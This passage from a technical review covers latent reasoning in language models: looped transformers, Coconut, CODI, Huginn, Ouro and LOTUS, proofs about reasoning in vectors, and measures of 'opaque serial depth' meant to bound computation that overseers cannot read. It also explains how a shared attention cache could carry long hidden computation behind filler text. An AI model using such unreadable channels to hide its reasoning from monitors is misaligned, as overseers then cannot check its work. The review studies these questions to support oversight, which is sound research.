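The model stores only 16 layers no matter how many times the block runs. One run gives a depth of 16, and 11 runs give 96, slightly more than the 94 layers of Qwen3-235B. With 32 runs, the depth is 264.

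Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, is a real model of this type. It has 2 opening layers, a block of 4 and 2 closing layers, so 32 runs give an effective depth of 132. If $e$ is the output of the opening layers and $s_i$ is the state after run $i$, the block $R$ computes

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}).$$

The state starts as random noise. The block receives $e$ again on every run. Otherwise, the result would depend entirely on the starting state, and Geiping and colleagues say the process would not be stable.

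Saunshi and colleagues prove that loops can replace a written chain of thought. For any transformer with $L$ layers that reads an input of fixed length $n$ and then writes $m$ tokens of reasoning, there is a looped transformer that gives the same output after $m$ loops without writing those tokens. The looped transformer needs a constant number of extra layers and attention heads, vectors wider by an amount that grows with $\log(n+m)$, and $m$ blank tokens after the input. The theorem assumes that the original model always picks its highest-scoring token, so it doesn't cover random sampling.

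In the proof, each loop fills in one blank position. A counter in the vectors tracks which position is next, and attention brings in the result from the position before it. An MLP then converts that result into the embedding of the token that the original model would have written. The looped model therefore goes through the same chain of thought inside its vectors.

This construction shows that long reasoning doesn't have to pass through written text. But it doesn't show that vectors have an advantage over text, because each step holds at most one token's worth of reasoning. It also takes a lot of computation. With a prompt of 100 tokens and 1,000 reasoning steps, the looped model runs 1,000 times over 1,100 positions, while a model that writes out its reasoning processes each position about once. 1,000 loops is also far more than the average of 32 that Geiping and colleagues used in training.

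### Following several paths at once

Zhu and colleagues give the main theoretical reason to think that vectors could do better than text. They study reachability in a directed graph, which is like a map of one-way streets. The model receives a list of streets, a starting point and two possible destinations, and must identify which destination is reachable from the starting point.

Suppose streets lead from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E. A model that writes one token per step has to choose between B and C, and may have to come back later. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input, as Coconut does. If $V_c$ is the set of places it can reach within $c$ steps, and $u_v$ is the embedding of place $v$, then its vector after $c$ steps is

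$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v.$$

After one step this is the sum of the embeddings for A, B and C, divided by $\sqrt{3}$. After two steps it also includes D and E.

Two layers are enough to do this. The first layer copies the start and end of each street to a marker token that follows the street in the prompt. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every street that starts at a place already in the sum and adds the places where those streets end. An MLP then removes weak components, which are noise from attention, and gives the others equal weight. To answer, the model compares the two destinations with the vector and picks the one with the stronger signal.

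Zhu and colleagues prove that the same weights work for every graph up to a chosen size, and that the number of steps only has to exceed the graph's diameter (the longest of the shortest routes between two places). The best known method for a constant-depth transformer that writes tokens takes a number of steps proportional to $n^2$ for $n$ places. But nobody has proved that writing must take that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question open. A written chain isn't limited to a single path, because it can list several places one after another. They also cite a proof that a transformer can solve the problem without intermediate tokens if its depth grows with $\log n$. On a map with a diameter of hundreds of streets, such a transformer could need far fewer layers in sequence than one that feeds a vector back hundreds of times.

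The construction also needs very wide vectors. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own perpendicular direction and uses three copies of that space, so a vocabulary of 200,000 would need more than 600,000 numbers per vector. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the three spaces could share a smaller number of dimensions if their directions were nearly perpendicular. That would reintroduce interference, which gets harder to filter out as the set grows because each place has a smaller weight in the sum (only 0.01 in a set of 10,000).

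Reachability is also an unusually favourable case because the model only needs to know which places it has reached. The vector records that, but not how the model reached them. To compare two explanations of a software fault, a model would have to remember which evidence supports which explanation. Adding everything into one vector would lose that information unless the model had another way to keep the explanations apart. The theorem makes it plausible that vectors can speed up some kinds of search, but it doesn't establish that they can carry several complete lines of argument.

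### Measuring depth between readable points

If loops and vector feedback allow long computations without text, people who supervise models need to know how long those computations can be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose measuring this with "opaque serial depth." They treat everything a model does to produce a response as one large circuit and mark some nodes, such as the written tokens, as interpretable. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked node.

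They measure length in basic operations, because what counts as a layer is partly a matter of convention. For the function $f$ between marked nodes,

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C} \max_{P \in C} \mathrm{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$ and $P$ is a path through it. The size limit excludes a giant table of every possible input and output, which would make any computation look shallow. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding up 1,152 numbers in pairs takes 11 steps.

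Finding the shallowest circuit that computes a function is generally infeasible, but the depth of any circuit that computes it is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B at full context length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the bound for the 1B model. If the model instead fed vectors back into itself without writing text, each step would add the depth of a whole forward pass.

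Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has developed a more specific version. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

$$L \cdot (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width of the vectors and $S$ the length of the text. The logarithms come from the sums inside attention and the MLPs. If the looped model with 16 stored layers has a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 86. Its depth is then 1,376 with one run of the block and 22,704 with 32 runs. Sheffield and colleagues say no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, a figure this model would pass at 24 runs. If it ran the block once per step but fed its vector back for 1,000 steps, its depth would be 1,376,000.

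Absolute depth figures mean little outside the counting convention that produced them. An earlier version of the work on Redwood Research's blog gives Gemma 3 1B a depth of 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure, because it counts more work as a single operation. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who keep their designs secret report depth as a multiple of a known model's. Even then, depth can be misleading, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high largely from a step in each layer that repeatedly rescales a group of 16 numbers, adding 12,200 to the total. That calculation has no learned parameters and couldn't contain a hidden plan, and Redwood Research calls the high score a flaw in the definition.

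### Who decides what counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which nodes are marked as interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues mark a model's tokens as interpretable if the model first learned them from material people can understand, and if developers haven't added outputs that lack a meaning people can understand or changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. A developer can check these conditions before training begins, but a chain of thought that turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as readable.

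They also considered marking any point where only a few bits get through, but decided against it because those bits may not be readable. A model could learn to reason in newly invented tokens, which carry few bits but have no meaning in any human language.

A written channel isn't necessarily readable either. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a model that uses a natural language autoencoder to turn its final activation into a long passage of text, then turns the text back into a vector and continues from it. Everything passes through English words, but if the reconstruction is nearly perfect, the model is in effect feeding its own vectors back to itself. Training could make the words an arbitrary code for those vectors, so Sheffield and colleagues count the process as opaque.

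When a model feeds back a weighted mixture of token embeddings, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixture as interpretable because it still consists of ordinary tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues would not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open whether Coconut's vectors are interpretable, and mention the logit lens as one possible way to interpret them. If a lens became good enough to justify marking middle-layer vectors as interpretable, a model's opaque serial depth would fall without any change to the model. Anyone calculating opaque serial depth must first decide whether people can read those vectors, so the result can't be used as evidence that they can't.

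### How a shared cache could undo the bound

The calculation so far assumes that each token a looped model writes interrupts its hidden computation. Whether it does depends on the cache, which stores what attention needs from earlier tokens. Normally, the model keeps a separate entry for each run of the block. A new token on its first run reads only what earlier tokens stored on their first run, so information from a later run can reach an earlier one only through the text.

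Separate entries take up a lot of memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that the cache grows in proportion to the number of loops, which makes many looped designs impractical on devices with limited memory. Geiping and colleagues describe a way to save memory. The model keeps only $k$ entries for each layer of the block and uses entry $i \bmod k$ on run $i$.

Suppose the block runs 8 times for each token and the cache has 4 entries, so run 5 overwrites the entry from run 1. The next token's first run then reads what the previous token stored on its fifth. That token continues to its own fifth run and stores the result for the token after it. With a block of 8 layers, each token can extend the hidden computation by about 32 layers. A response of 1,000 tokens could therefore contain a path of about 32,000 layers that never passes through a written word, and the words themselves could be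 filler. If runs didn't share cache entries, the limit would be 72 layers however long the response was.

Sheffield and colleagues accept this argument and say that depth would then grow linearly with the number of tokens. Using few loops per token therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that depth stays low over a whole response. A statement about a model's depth, such as OpenAI's about Astra, needs to specify whether it covers one token or the whole response.

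The argument shows that the path exists, but not that a model uses it. Geiping and colleagues report that their model still works when cache sharing is added after training, so the model had not been trained to pass intermediate results along this path. Training it to do so would be slow, as with vector feedback, because each position would have to wait for the one before it.

### From hand-built weights to trained ones

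The theorems on loops and reachability prove that suitable weights exist by constructing them by hand, but training might never find them. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) partly addresses this for reachability by analysing how a simplified two-layer transformer changes as it trains. It tracks how strongly the model favours the streets leading out of places it has already reached. Under mild assumptions, this preference stays bounded during training, so the model keeps several options open instead of committing to one too early. The behaviour of small trained models fits this account, but the analysis doesn't extend to large language models or to problems less structured than a map.

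The hand-built models are also easy to read. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, you can tell which places the model has reached by comparing its vector with each place's embedding. In Saunshi and colleagues' proof, every loop produces the embedding of an ordinary token. So a model can do long calculations without writing text and still be completely transparent, at least if someone designs it that way. Training that rewards only correct answers does not reward keeping the vectors readable, and the theorems would also hold for weights that nobody could interpret.

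## Experiments that train models to reason in vectors

Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to represent intermediate reasoning steps as vectors. These experiments test whether a model can reason with vectors that no one has interpreted. Coconut and CODI feed the last layer's activation back in as the next input. Huginn and Ouro instead run the same layers several times before producing each token.

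### Coconut: removing the text in stages

Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, switches between writing text and passing itself vectors. With $h_t$ for the last activation at position $t$ and $y_{t+1}$ for the next token, the next input is

$$e_{t+1} = \begin{cases} h_t & \text{in vector mode,} \\ \mathrm{Emb}(y_{t+1}) & \text{in text mode.} \end{cases}$$

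A marker after the question starts vector mode. After a fixed number of vectors, another marker ends it, and the model writes its answer.

An ordinary pretrained model has never received its own activations as input, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues train a model on written solutions and remove the text one step at a time. One training problem asks how much a man pays per year to have his grass cut, and its solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. The model first learns to write all four. Then two vectors replace "4 − 2 = 2", and the model learns to write the other three steps after them. The next two steps are replaced in turn, each by two more vectors. The last stage deletes the fourth step without adding vectors, so the model learns to produce six vectors after the question and then answer 300.

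The training loss covers only the text that comes after the vectors, so a vector only has to help the model predict that text and doesn't have to summarise the step it replaced.

The main results are dated, since they come from 2024 and use GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GPT-2 answered 34.1% correctly when trained with Coconut, 16.5% when trained to answer immediately, and 42.9% when trained to write out its steps. Coconut took 0.09 seconds per problem, while writing out the steps took 0.26 seconds.

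Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, against 77.5% for written reasoning. ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles about invented categories ("Every shumpus is a rempus") with many dead ends. Hao and colleagues attribute the gain to the model tracking several paths at once, as in the theory of reachability. But one of their controls makes that doubtful. A model that went through the same training stages, but got no vectors in place of the deleted text, scored 95.5%, so nearly all of the advantage on ProsQA came from the training schedule. The same control scored only 21.6% on GSM8K, so the vectors did contribute there.

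The stages were essential. When Hao and colleagues skipped them and trained the model directly on questions, six vectors and answers, its accuracy on GSM8K was 14.4%, no better than answering immediately. The method helped larger models less. With one vector per written step, Llama 3.2-3B scored 31.7%, up from 26.0% when it answered immediately, and Llama 3-8B scored 43.6%, up from 42.2%. Hao and colleagues suggest that the change to vectors is harder for larger models because they have had so much training on language.

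### CODI: copying one activation

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stages with distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The same network is both teacher and student. It learns to write the full solution and the answer as the teacher, while as the student it receives only the question, produces six vectors by feedback and then answers. A small network adjusts each vector before it goes back in.

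In both parts, the words "The answer is:" come just before the answer. By the time the teacher reaches the colon, its activations there should contain whatever it worked out in writing, because the next token depends on them. Training pulls the student's activations at the colon towards the teacher's, at each of the $M$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M} \big| h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{\ell}_{\text{student}} \big|.$$

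The first two terms are ordinary prediction errors on the teacher's text and the student's answer. The last term changes only the student, so the teacher doesn't become more like a student that hasn't learned anything yet.

Without that last term, accuracy on GSM8K with GPT-2 fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also had to delete the final step from the teacher's solutions. If a solution includes "100 × 3 = 300", the teacher can copy 300 from that step, and its activation at the colon no longer needs to reflect the reasoning. Accuracy fell to 31.7% when the final step was left in.

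On GPT-2, CODI answered 43.7% of problems correctly, compared with 44.1% for written steps, and was about 2.7 times as fast. On Llama 3.2-1B, it scored 55.6% and took 0.27 seconds per problem, while written steps scored 61.6% and took 0.73 seconds. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare equations, CODI scored 49.7% and still took 0.27 seconds, while writing the steps scored 54.1% and took 1.62 seconds.

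Accuracy peaked at six vectors for both CODI and Coconut. Shen and colleagues say this is because most of these problems need no more than six steps, and because longer sequences of vectors are harder to train.

### Huginn and Ouro: repeating layers

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 800 billion tokens of public text, code and mathematics. They used the usual objective of predicting the next token. They varied the number of loops at random between training steps so that the model would work at many depths. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight loops.

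The loops clearly improve Huginn's accuracy. On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt and the model writing out its steps, Huginn got nothing right with one loop and 42% right with 32, under lenient marking. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version without loops on part of the same data. After 180 billion tokens, it scored 2.2% and the looped model scored 10.2%. Both had trained on the same data by then, but the looped model had used far more computation. Training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters on the same text. OLMo-2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters trained on five times as much text, scored 66%.

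Huginn was still writing its reasoning in that test. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested the model with instructions not to, and found that running more loops didn't make up for the missing written reasoning. Huginn's loops seem to improve each written step without replacing the steps.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, used nearly ten times as much text. Their Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and run their whole stack of 24 or 48 layers four times. After each loop, a small component called an exit gate gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there, if the model hasn't stopped already. The probability of having stopped by loop $n$ is then

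$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_t).$$

If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 for the first three loops, the cumulative probability of stopping is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, and a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after the second loop. Training would otherwise push nearly all the probability onto the last loop, so Zhu, Wang and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards spreading it across the loops. The gate doesn't necessarily save time. Raschka notes that one released version of the code computes all the loops before choosing an output.

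The larger Ouro model did about as well as Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model with three times as many parameters. It scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (55.7% to 53.7%), and on the competition problems in MATH500 (90.9% to 62.3%), but lower on GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. Four loops through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation per token as one pass through 10 billion, so Ouro mainly saves memory for storing weights. The training data also differed, and the later stages of Ouro's training contained a lot of mathematics, including worked solutions, which could explain part of its lead on MATH500.

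The versions of Ouro built for hard problems also reason in text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them on 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code from datasets for written reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger version solved 64.7% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 73.0% for Qwen3-8B. Ouro is good evidence that developers can train looped models on trillions of tokens, but it provides little evidence about whether such models could reason without writing text.

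### The gap above one billion parameters

CODI nearly matched written reasoning on GPT-2, but not on larger models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, June 2026) reported that no earlier latent method matched written reasoning on mathematics in models above one billion parameters, and that the gap widened with size. The paper also proposed a method, LOTUS, that nearly closes the gap. The table gives the paper's GSM8K scores in percent. SIM-CoT adds to CODI a separate decoder trained to recover each written step from its vector.

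| Base model | Immediate answer | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 19.1 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 28.8 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 38.3 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

In the Llama versions, LOTUS puts 150 placeholder positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25. Each block stands for one written step and each position for one token of that step. The model processes all 150 at once, adds the resulting vectors to the placeholders' embeddings $E$, and runs again:

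$$h^{(t)} = f(E + h^{(t-1)}).$$

After six loops, the unembedding turns the vector at each position into a score for every token, and training rewards a high score for the token at that position in the written solution. A separate loss trains the answer. When the model is in use, it skips this unembedding and writes its answer directly from the vectors.

On the 3B model, the reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds with LOTUS and 339 with compact written solutions. When the solutions were in full sentences, it took 141 milliseconds with LOTUS and 964 with written text, and accuracy was 68.1% and 68.4% respectively. LOTUS saves waiting time but not computation, because it processes 150 positions at least six times, while the compact written solutions average about 25 tokens. Fan and colleagues timed one question at a time, when a GPU has spare capacity, so the speedup would probably be smaller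 on a busy server.

One of their controls is the most direct test of the argument from opacity. When they removed the loss that ties the vectors to written steps and trained the looped 3B model on final answers alone, it still scored 63.3%, although nothing in its training specified what the vectors should mean. That is 25 points better than answering immediately and slightly better than CODI with SIM-CoT, but 8 points worse than written reasoning. Coconut's failure without its stages supports the argument, but that experiment used GPT-2, a far weaker model, and produced its vectors one at a time.

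Scores for the same method can differ widely between set-ups. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for Qwen3-4B of 16.9% with Coconut and 7.3% with CODI, against 83.1% with written reasoning and 27.4% with immediate answers. By these figures, latent training made the model worse than no reasoning at all. Yet Fan and colleagues got 60.8% from CODI on a slightly smaller model. Chang and colleagues took their figures for the older methods from earlier papers. A gap of more than 50 points between two models of similar size is more likely to come from differences in training than from a limit on reasoning in vectors.

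### Training in sequence, without a text to copy

Coconut can't train on all its reasoning steps in parallel, as is possible with text, because each vector depends on the one before. Training with $n$ vectors takes $n + 1$ passes in a row, and the error signal has to travel back through the whole chain. Shen and colleagues warn that even with six vectors, the first is at least six steps away from the answer that trains it, and that longer reasoning would make this worse.

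Researchers have tried to fix this by refining many vectors together. LOTUS uses six loops, however many positions it has. Two earlier methods, PCCoT and KaVa, refine 24 vectors in three rounds, but with full-sentence solutions on the 3B model they reached only 47.6% and 60.0%. LOTUS's score rose with the number of loops used in training, from 14.6% with two to 52.6% with four and 70.0% with six. Looped models such as Huginn process the positions of a text in parallel during training, but *LoopCoder-v2* points out that every loop is another full pass through the block, so the time per token grows with the number of loops. The makers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model from July 2026, chose two loops. According to Raschka, they found that further loops brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable.

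Training the vectors is also difficult because there is no text to supervise them. Every token in a written solution is a target that the model can get right or wrong, but a vector in the middle of a calculation has no correct value to look up. Chen and colleagues distinguish methods that train only the readable output, as Coconut does, from those that give the vectors their own targets. These targets can be a teacher model's activations, a compressed copy of the teacher's attention cache or, as in SIM-CoT and LOTUS, the words of the written step.

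No person has to read the vectors for these methods to work, but the methods all learn from written solutions. This is probably why they do best on school mathematics, where worked solutions are plentiful. It may also limit what they can learn, because training a vector to match a written step does little to make it contain anything the text couldn't express. Huginn and Ouro learn from ordinary text, so they need no special solutions. But Chen and colleagues say that with latent reasoning in pretraining generally, it is hard to tell whether a gain comes from reasoning or just from a more capable network.

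### Sampling and reinforcement learning

Raschka explains that current reasoning models, including GPT-6 Astra, learn through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The attempts therefore have to differ, which they do in text because the software draws each token at random. Coconut and CODI are deterministic, so the same question always produces the same vectors. This means there are no different attempts for GRPO to compare or for a majority vote to choose between.

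Adding randomness is the obvious remedy. Shen and colleagues suggest methods such as randomly switching off parts of the network or generating the vectors with a diffusion model, but leave them for later work. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) treats the whole set of vectors as a random draw that depends on the question. Flow matching trains a network to gradually turn random noise into such a draw, developing all the vectors together. Other methods that Chen and colleagues survey feed a weighted mixture of token embeddings back into the model and then apply GRPO or similar algorithms, often with a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

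Chang and colleagues replace continuous vectors with a fixed set of new tokens. To make the tokens, they render written solutions as images, compress the images with a model built for reading documents, and sort the results into the fixed set. The language model then learns to write these tokens as if they were words, so standard training, sampling and GRPO all work. Part of the reward comes from an automatic check, in which a decoder turns the new tokens back into text and a separate copy of the language model tries to answer the question from that text. They report better accuracy than earlier latent methods on five sets of problems. The new tokens are discrete but aren't words that a person could read directly, so this result suggests that much of the difficulty of reasoning in vectors comes from the lack of discrete steps.

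Looped models sample ordinary tokens, so they should avoid the problem, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues got no significant gain from reinforcement learning on Ouro. The fast software that generates practice attempts expects every token to pass through the same number of layers, which conflicts with the exit gate. They first generated text with all four loops, then applied the gate and computed the loss from an earlier loop, which didn't help. Then they fixed the number of loops at four. Training ran normally, but the model didn't improve on its fine-tuned version. They suspect that models this small had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning, which would make Ouro's size a likelier cause than its loops.

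### Errors that nothing rounds off

Suppose a model has worked out that the next number is 7, but its vector is slightly off. If it writes "7", the next input is the exact embedding of "7" and the deviation disappears. If it feeds the vector back instead, the deviation stays in the input. If each step enlarged an error by 10%, the error would be 1.8 times its original size after six steps and nearly 14,000 times after 100. Real networks don't behave so regularly, and training can teach them to shrink errors, but chains of six vectors barely test whether errors build up. Writing text can also make an error worse, because the sampler may draw "8" by mistake and turn a small deviation into a wrong number.

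Models that reason in repeated vector steps can be hard to train. In the first attempt to train Huginn, each loop made the vectors at different positions more alike until they were nearly identical, and learning stalled. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. Geiping and colleagues fixed this with extra rescaling inside each layer, a learned way of mixing the input back in on every loop, and a much lower learning rate. None of this had mattered at small scale. Ouro's developers cut its loops from eight to four after sudden jumps in the loss. Coconut became unstable when Hao and colleagues replaced each written step with three vectors instead of two.

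The other approach is to restore the rounding. Chang and colleagues do this directly by using a fixed set of tokens, so the model can pass on only one of a limited number of vectors. LOTUS gets part of the benefit by keeping the number of loops small. Adding a seventh loop, one more than in training, lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 69.3%. This small drop suggests that the model stays stable over one extra loop, but gives no sign that it could use further loops to think for longer.

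### What small models and narrow tasks can show

All the feedback results above come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most from far smaller ones. Size can change the result in either direction. CODI nearly tied at 124 million parameters but was 11 points behind at 3 billion. Mixture-of-Recursions, a looped design from 2025 that Raschka describes, did worse than ordinary transformers at the smallest size but caught up and often moved ahead as both grew. LOTUS's near-tie at 3 billion parameters could therefore become a deficit or a lead at 300 billion.

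The tasks are a more serious limit than the sizes. About 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, which is why LOTUS has six blocks. If a problem needs more, the model writes out the remaining steps as text. A current model working on a proof or a large program may write many thousands of tokens, trying and abandoning approaches, and the number of steps isn't known in advance. Fan and colleagues tested only mathematics and list adjustable lengths as future work.

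A narrow task can also make reasoning in vectors look more effective than it is, as ProsQA did. *OneLatent* (2026) reports that a recommendation model with 9 billion parameters scored 0.2008 with latent reasoning, 8% above the best alternative. But written reasoning doesn't reliably improve recommendations, so outperforming it on this task is weak evidence for latent reasoning.

Even so, a model as small as Llama 3.2-3B learned to use vectors from final answers alone, which is enough to refute the claim that models can't use them until people understand them. Experiments on small models don't show that the same training would work for reasoning a thousand times as long. Unstable loops or accumulated errors could stop it, whether or not people could read the vectors.

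## Whether the vectors of latent reasoning models can be read

The vectors that Coconut and CODI feed back into the model should be easier to read than those in the middle layers of an ordinary model. They come from the last layer, whose output the unembedding normally converts into token predictions, and there are usually only six per problem. Most experiments use the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, so researchers can compare each reading with a written solution.

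### One problem through six vectors

Suppose a team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then each member recruits 2 people. The team ends up with 24 members, because 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Interpretability researchers gave problems like this to a CODI version of Llama 3.2-1B and applied the logit lens to its vectors. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) summarise the finding that, on three-step problems, the third and fifth vectors store the first two results (8 and 16 in this example).

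| Vector | Top reading | Effect of swapping in an average from problems with other results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing clear | None |
| 2 | Nothing clear | None |
| 3 | 8 | Accuracy falls |
| 4 | Nothing clear | None |
| 5 | 16 | Accuracy falls |
| 6 | Nothing clear | None |

The answer, 24, never appears. CODI's training drops the last step from the written solutions, so the model apparently adds 8 and 16 only when it produces the answer.

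The swaps used 20 problem templates, each filled with 10 combinations of numbers. Accuracy didn't change when the replacement for the third or fifth vector came from problems with the same intermediate result. Replacing the fifth vector with the average vector for a different number changed some answers to the value that number implied. This didn't happen very often, but it happened much more often than with a random vector.

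In the strictest test, the researchers blurred the numbers in the question by averaging over many versions of it, and the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring its original vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact questions. Vectors from other problems with the same two intermediate results worked just as well, so the model seems to have used little else in them. This is good evidence that the readings were right, but the test covered only problems with exactly two intermediate results and numbers from 1 to 10.

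### Finding whole solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for complete solutions to a wider range of problems. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B, unembedded each latent vector and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. A search program then worked backwards from the answer and checked that the inputs to each step appeared before its result.

In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the first vector had 3 and 10 near the top of its list, and the second had 30 at the top. The fourth vector's list contained 5 and 8, and the fifth had 40 at the top. The last vector had 70, the answer.

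When the models answered correctly, the search found a complete solution 93% of the time for Coconut on GPT-2 and 65–71% of the time for the other three models. If the program can't take inputs straight from the question, these rates fall to 65% and 8–17%. Those three models seem to store the results of steps and get the other numbers from the question.

Ten tokens per vector allow many accidental matches, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for the solutions to five unrelated problems with the same number of steps. They found even the best-matching of these five solutions only 2% to 8% of the time.

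An auditor usually won't have the solution in advance, so the researchers treat the top whole number at each vector as the result of a step and list the calculations that could have produced it. They then change a number in the question to see which calculation did. If Carmen's 30 came from 10 × 3, changing the 10 to 12 should change the reading to 36.

They tried three such changes for each step on a set of 460 problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, they recovered a full chain of reasoning for 93% of correct answers if at least one change had to work, and for 67% if all three did. They recovered chains much less often for wrong answers, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points. An auditor could therefore treat a missing chain as a sign that an answer is unreliable, though it wouldn't show what went wrong.

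### How often the models need their vectors

Reading a vector helps explain a model's answer only if the answer depends on that vector. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested for this dependence by ending the vector stage early. On two sets of logic puzzles, ProsQA and PrOntoQA, the latent models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their steps to reach their final answer.

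*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports what happened to accuracy, in percent, when its researchers removed every vector from models built on GPT-2.

| Model | Task | With vectors | Without vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | ProsQA | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| CODI | ProsQA | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Coconut | GSM8K | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | GSM8K | 41.8 | 25.6 |

The vectors clearly matter for arithmetic in these models. But the models were never trained to answer without the six preceding vectors, so removing them exaggerates how much the task requires them.

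To correct for this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, reason in vectors or write out their steps, all with the same weights. On the logic puzzles, Coconut did no better with vectors than without, and for CODI the difference was at most 0.4 points. Even on GSM8K, the largest gain over immediate answers was 5.9 points, and two of the four models did slightly better without vectors. Shen and colleagues had reported a gain of 24.7 points for CODI on Llama 3.2-1B, but most of that gain probably came from training on written solutions, because they compared CODI with a separate model that had never trained on them.

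So these models can come to depend on their vectors for arithmetic, but with slightly different training they can learn to do nearly as well without the vectors.

### The same patterns without feedback

Training on written solutions might also put readable numbers into a model's vectors even if the model doesn't reason with them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tests this with a model that goes through Coconut's training stages but receives a fixed set of learned tokens where Coconut would receive its own vectors. This model doesn't feed its last-layer output at one thought position into the first layer at the next.

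This control produced the same patterns researchers had taken as signs of latent reasoning. On ProsQA, its thought positions first gave weight to several categories that could lead to the answer and then mostly to the right ones, as Coconut's did. On GSM8K, the logit lens found correct intermediate results in the control more often than in CODI, although the control solved only 26.4% of the problems. Finding an intermediate result in a vector therefore doesn't show that feeding vectors back into the model produced it.

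The researchers also trained a Coconut model whose training examples sometimes came from the wrong stage of the curriculum. This model still fed its vectors back in as input, but on ProsQA it reversed the pattern, and the weight on correct categories fell at later vectors. On GSM8K, removing its vectors raised its accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%.

The vectors still affect the model's output on some tasks. In another experiment, the researchers ran the model on one problem, then ran it on a second problem with a different answer and inserted all the vectors from the first. For Coconut and CODI on GSM8K, this restored the first problem's output better than inserting activations anywhere else. On ProsQA it had no effect.

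The control weakens Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search for known solutions, which they call correlational. Their method for unknown solutions is stronger because the reading has to change with the question, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the vector, which the swaps on the team problem do show.

### One path or several

In theory, a vector can represent every place a model has reached in a graph. Hao and colleagues thought Coconut did something like this on ProsQA, because its first vector gave some probability to several options and its second concentrated on one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that that option was usually the final answer. On their account, the model had settled on its answer early and wasn't exploring.

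Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, reach the same conclusion. Their Coconut version of GPT-2 scored 99.0% on ProsQA with six vectors and 96.6% with none. At each vector, they compared the probabilities of the correct next step, wrong next steps and the final answer. The final answer was the most probable from the beginning. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next step was the most probable until the end, when the final answer overtook it.

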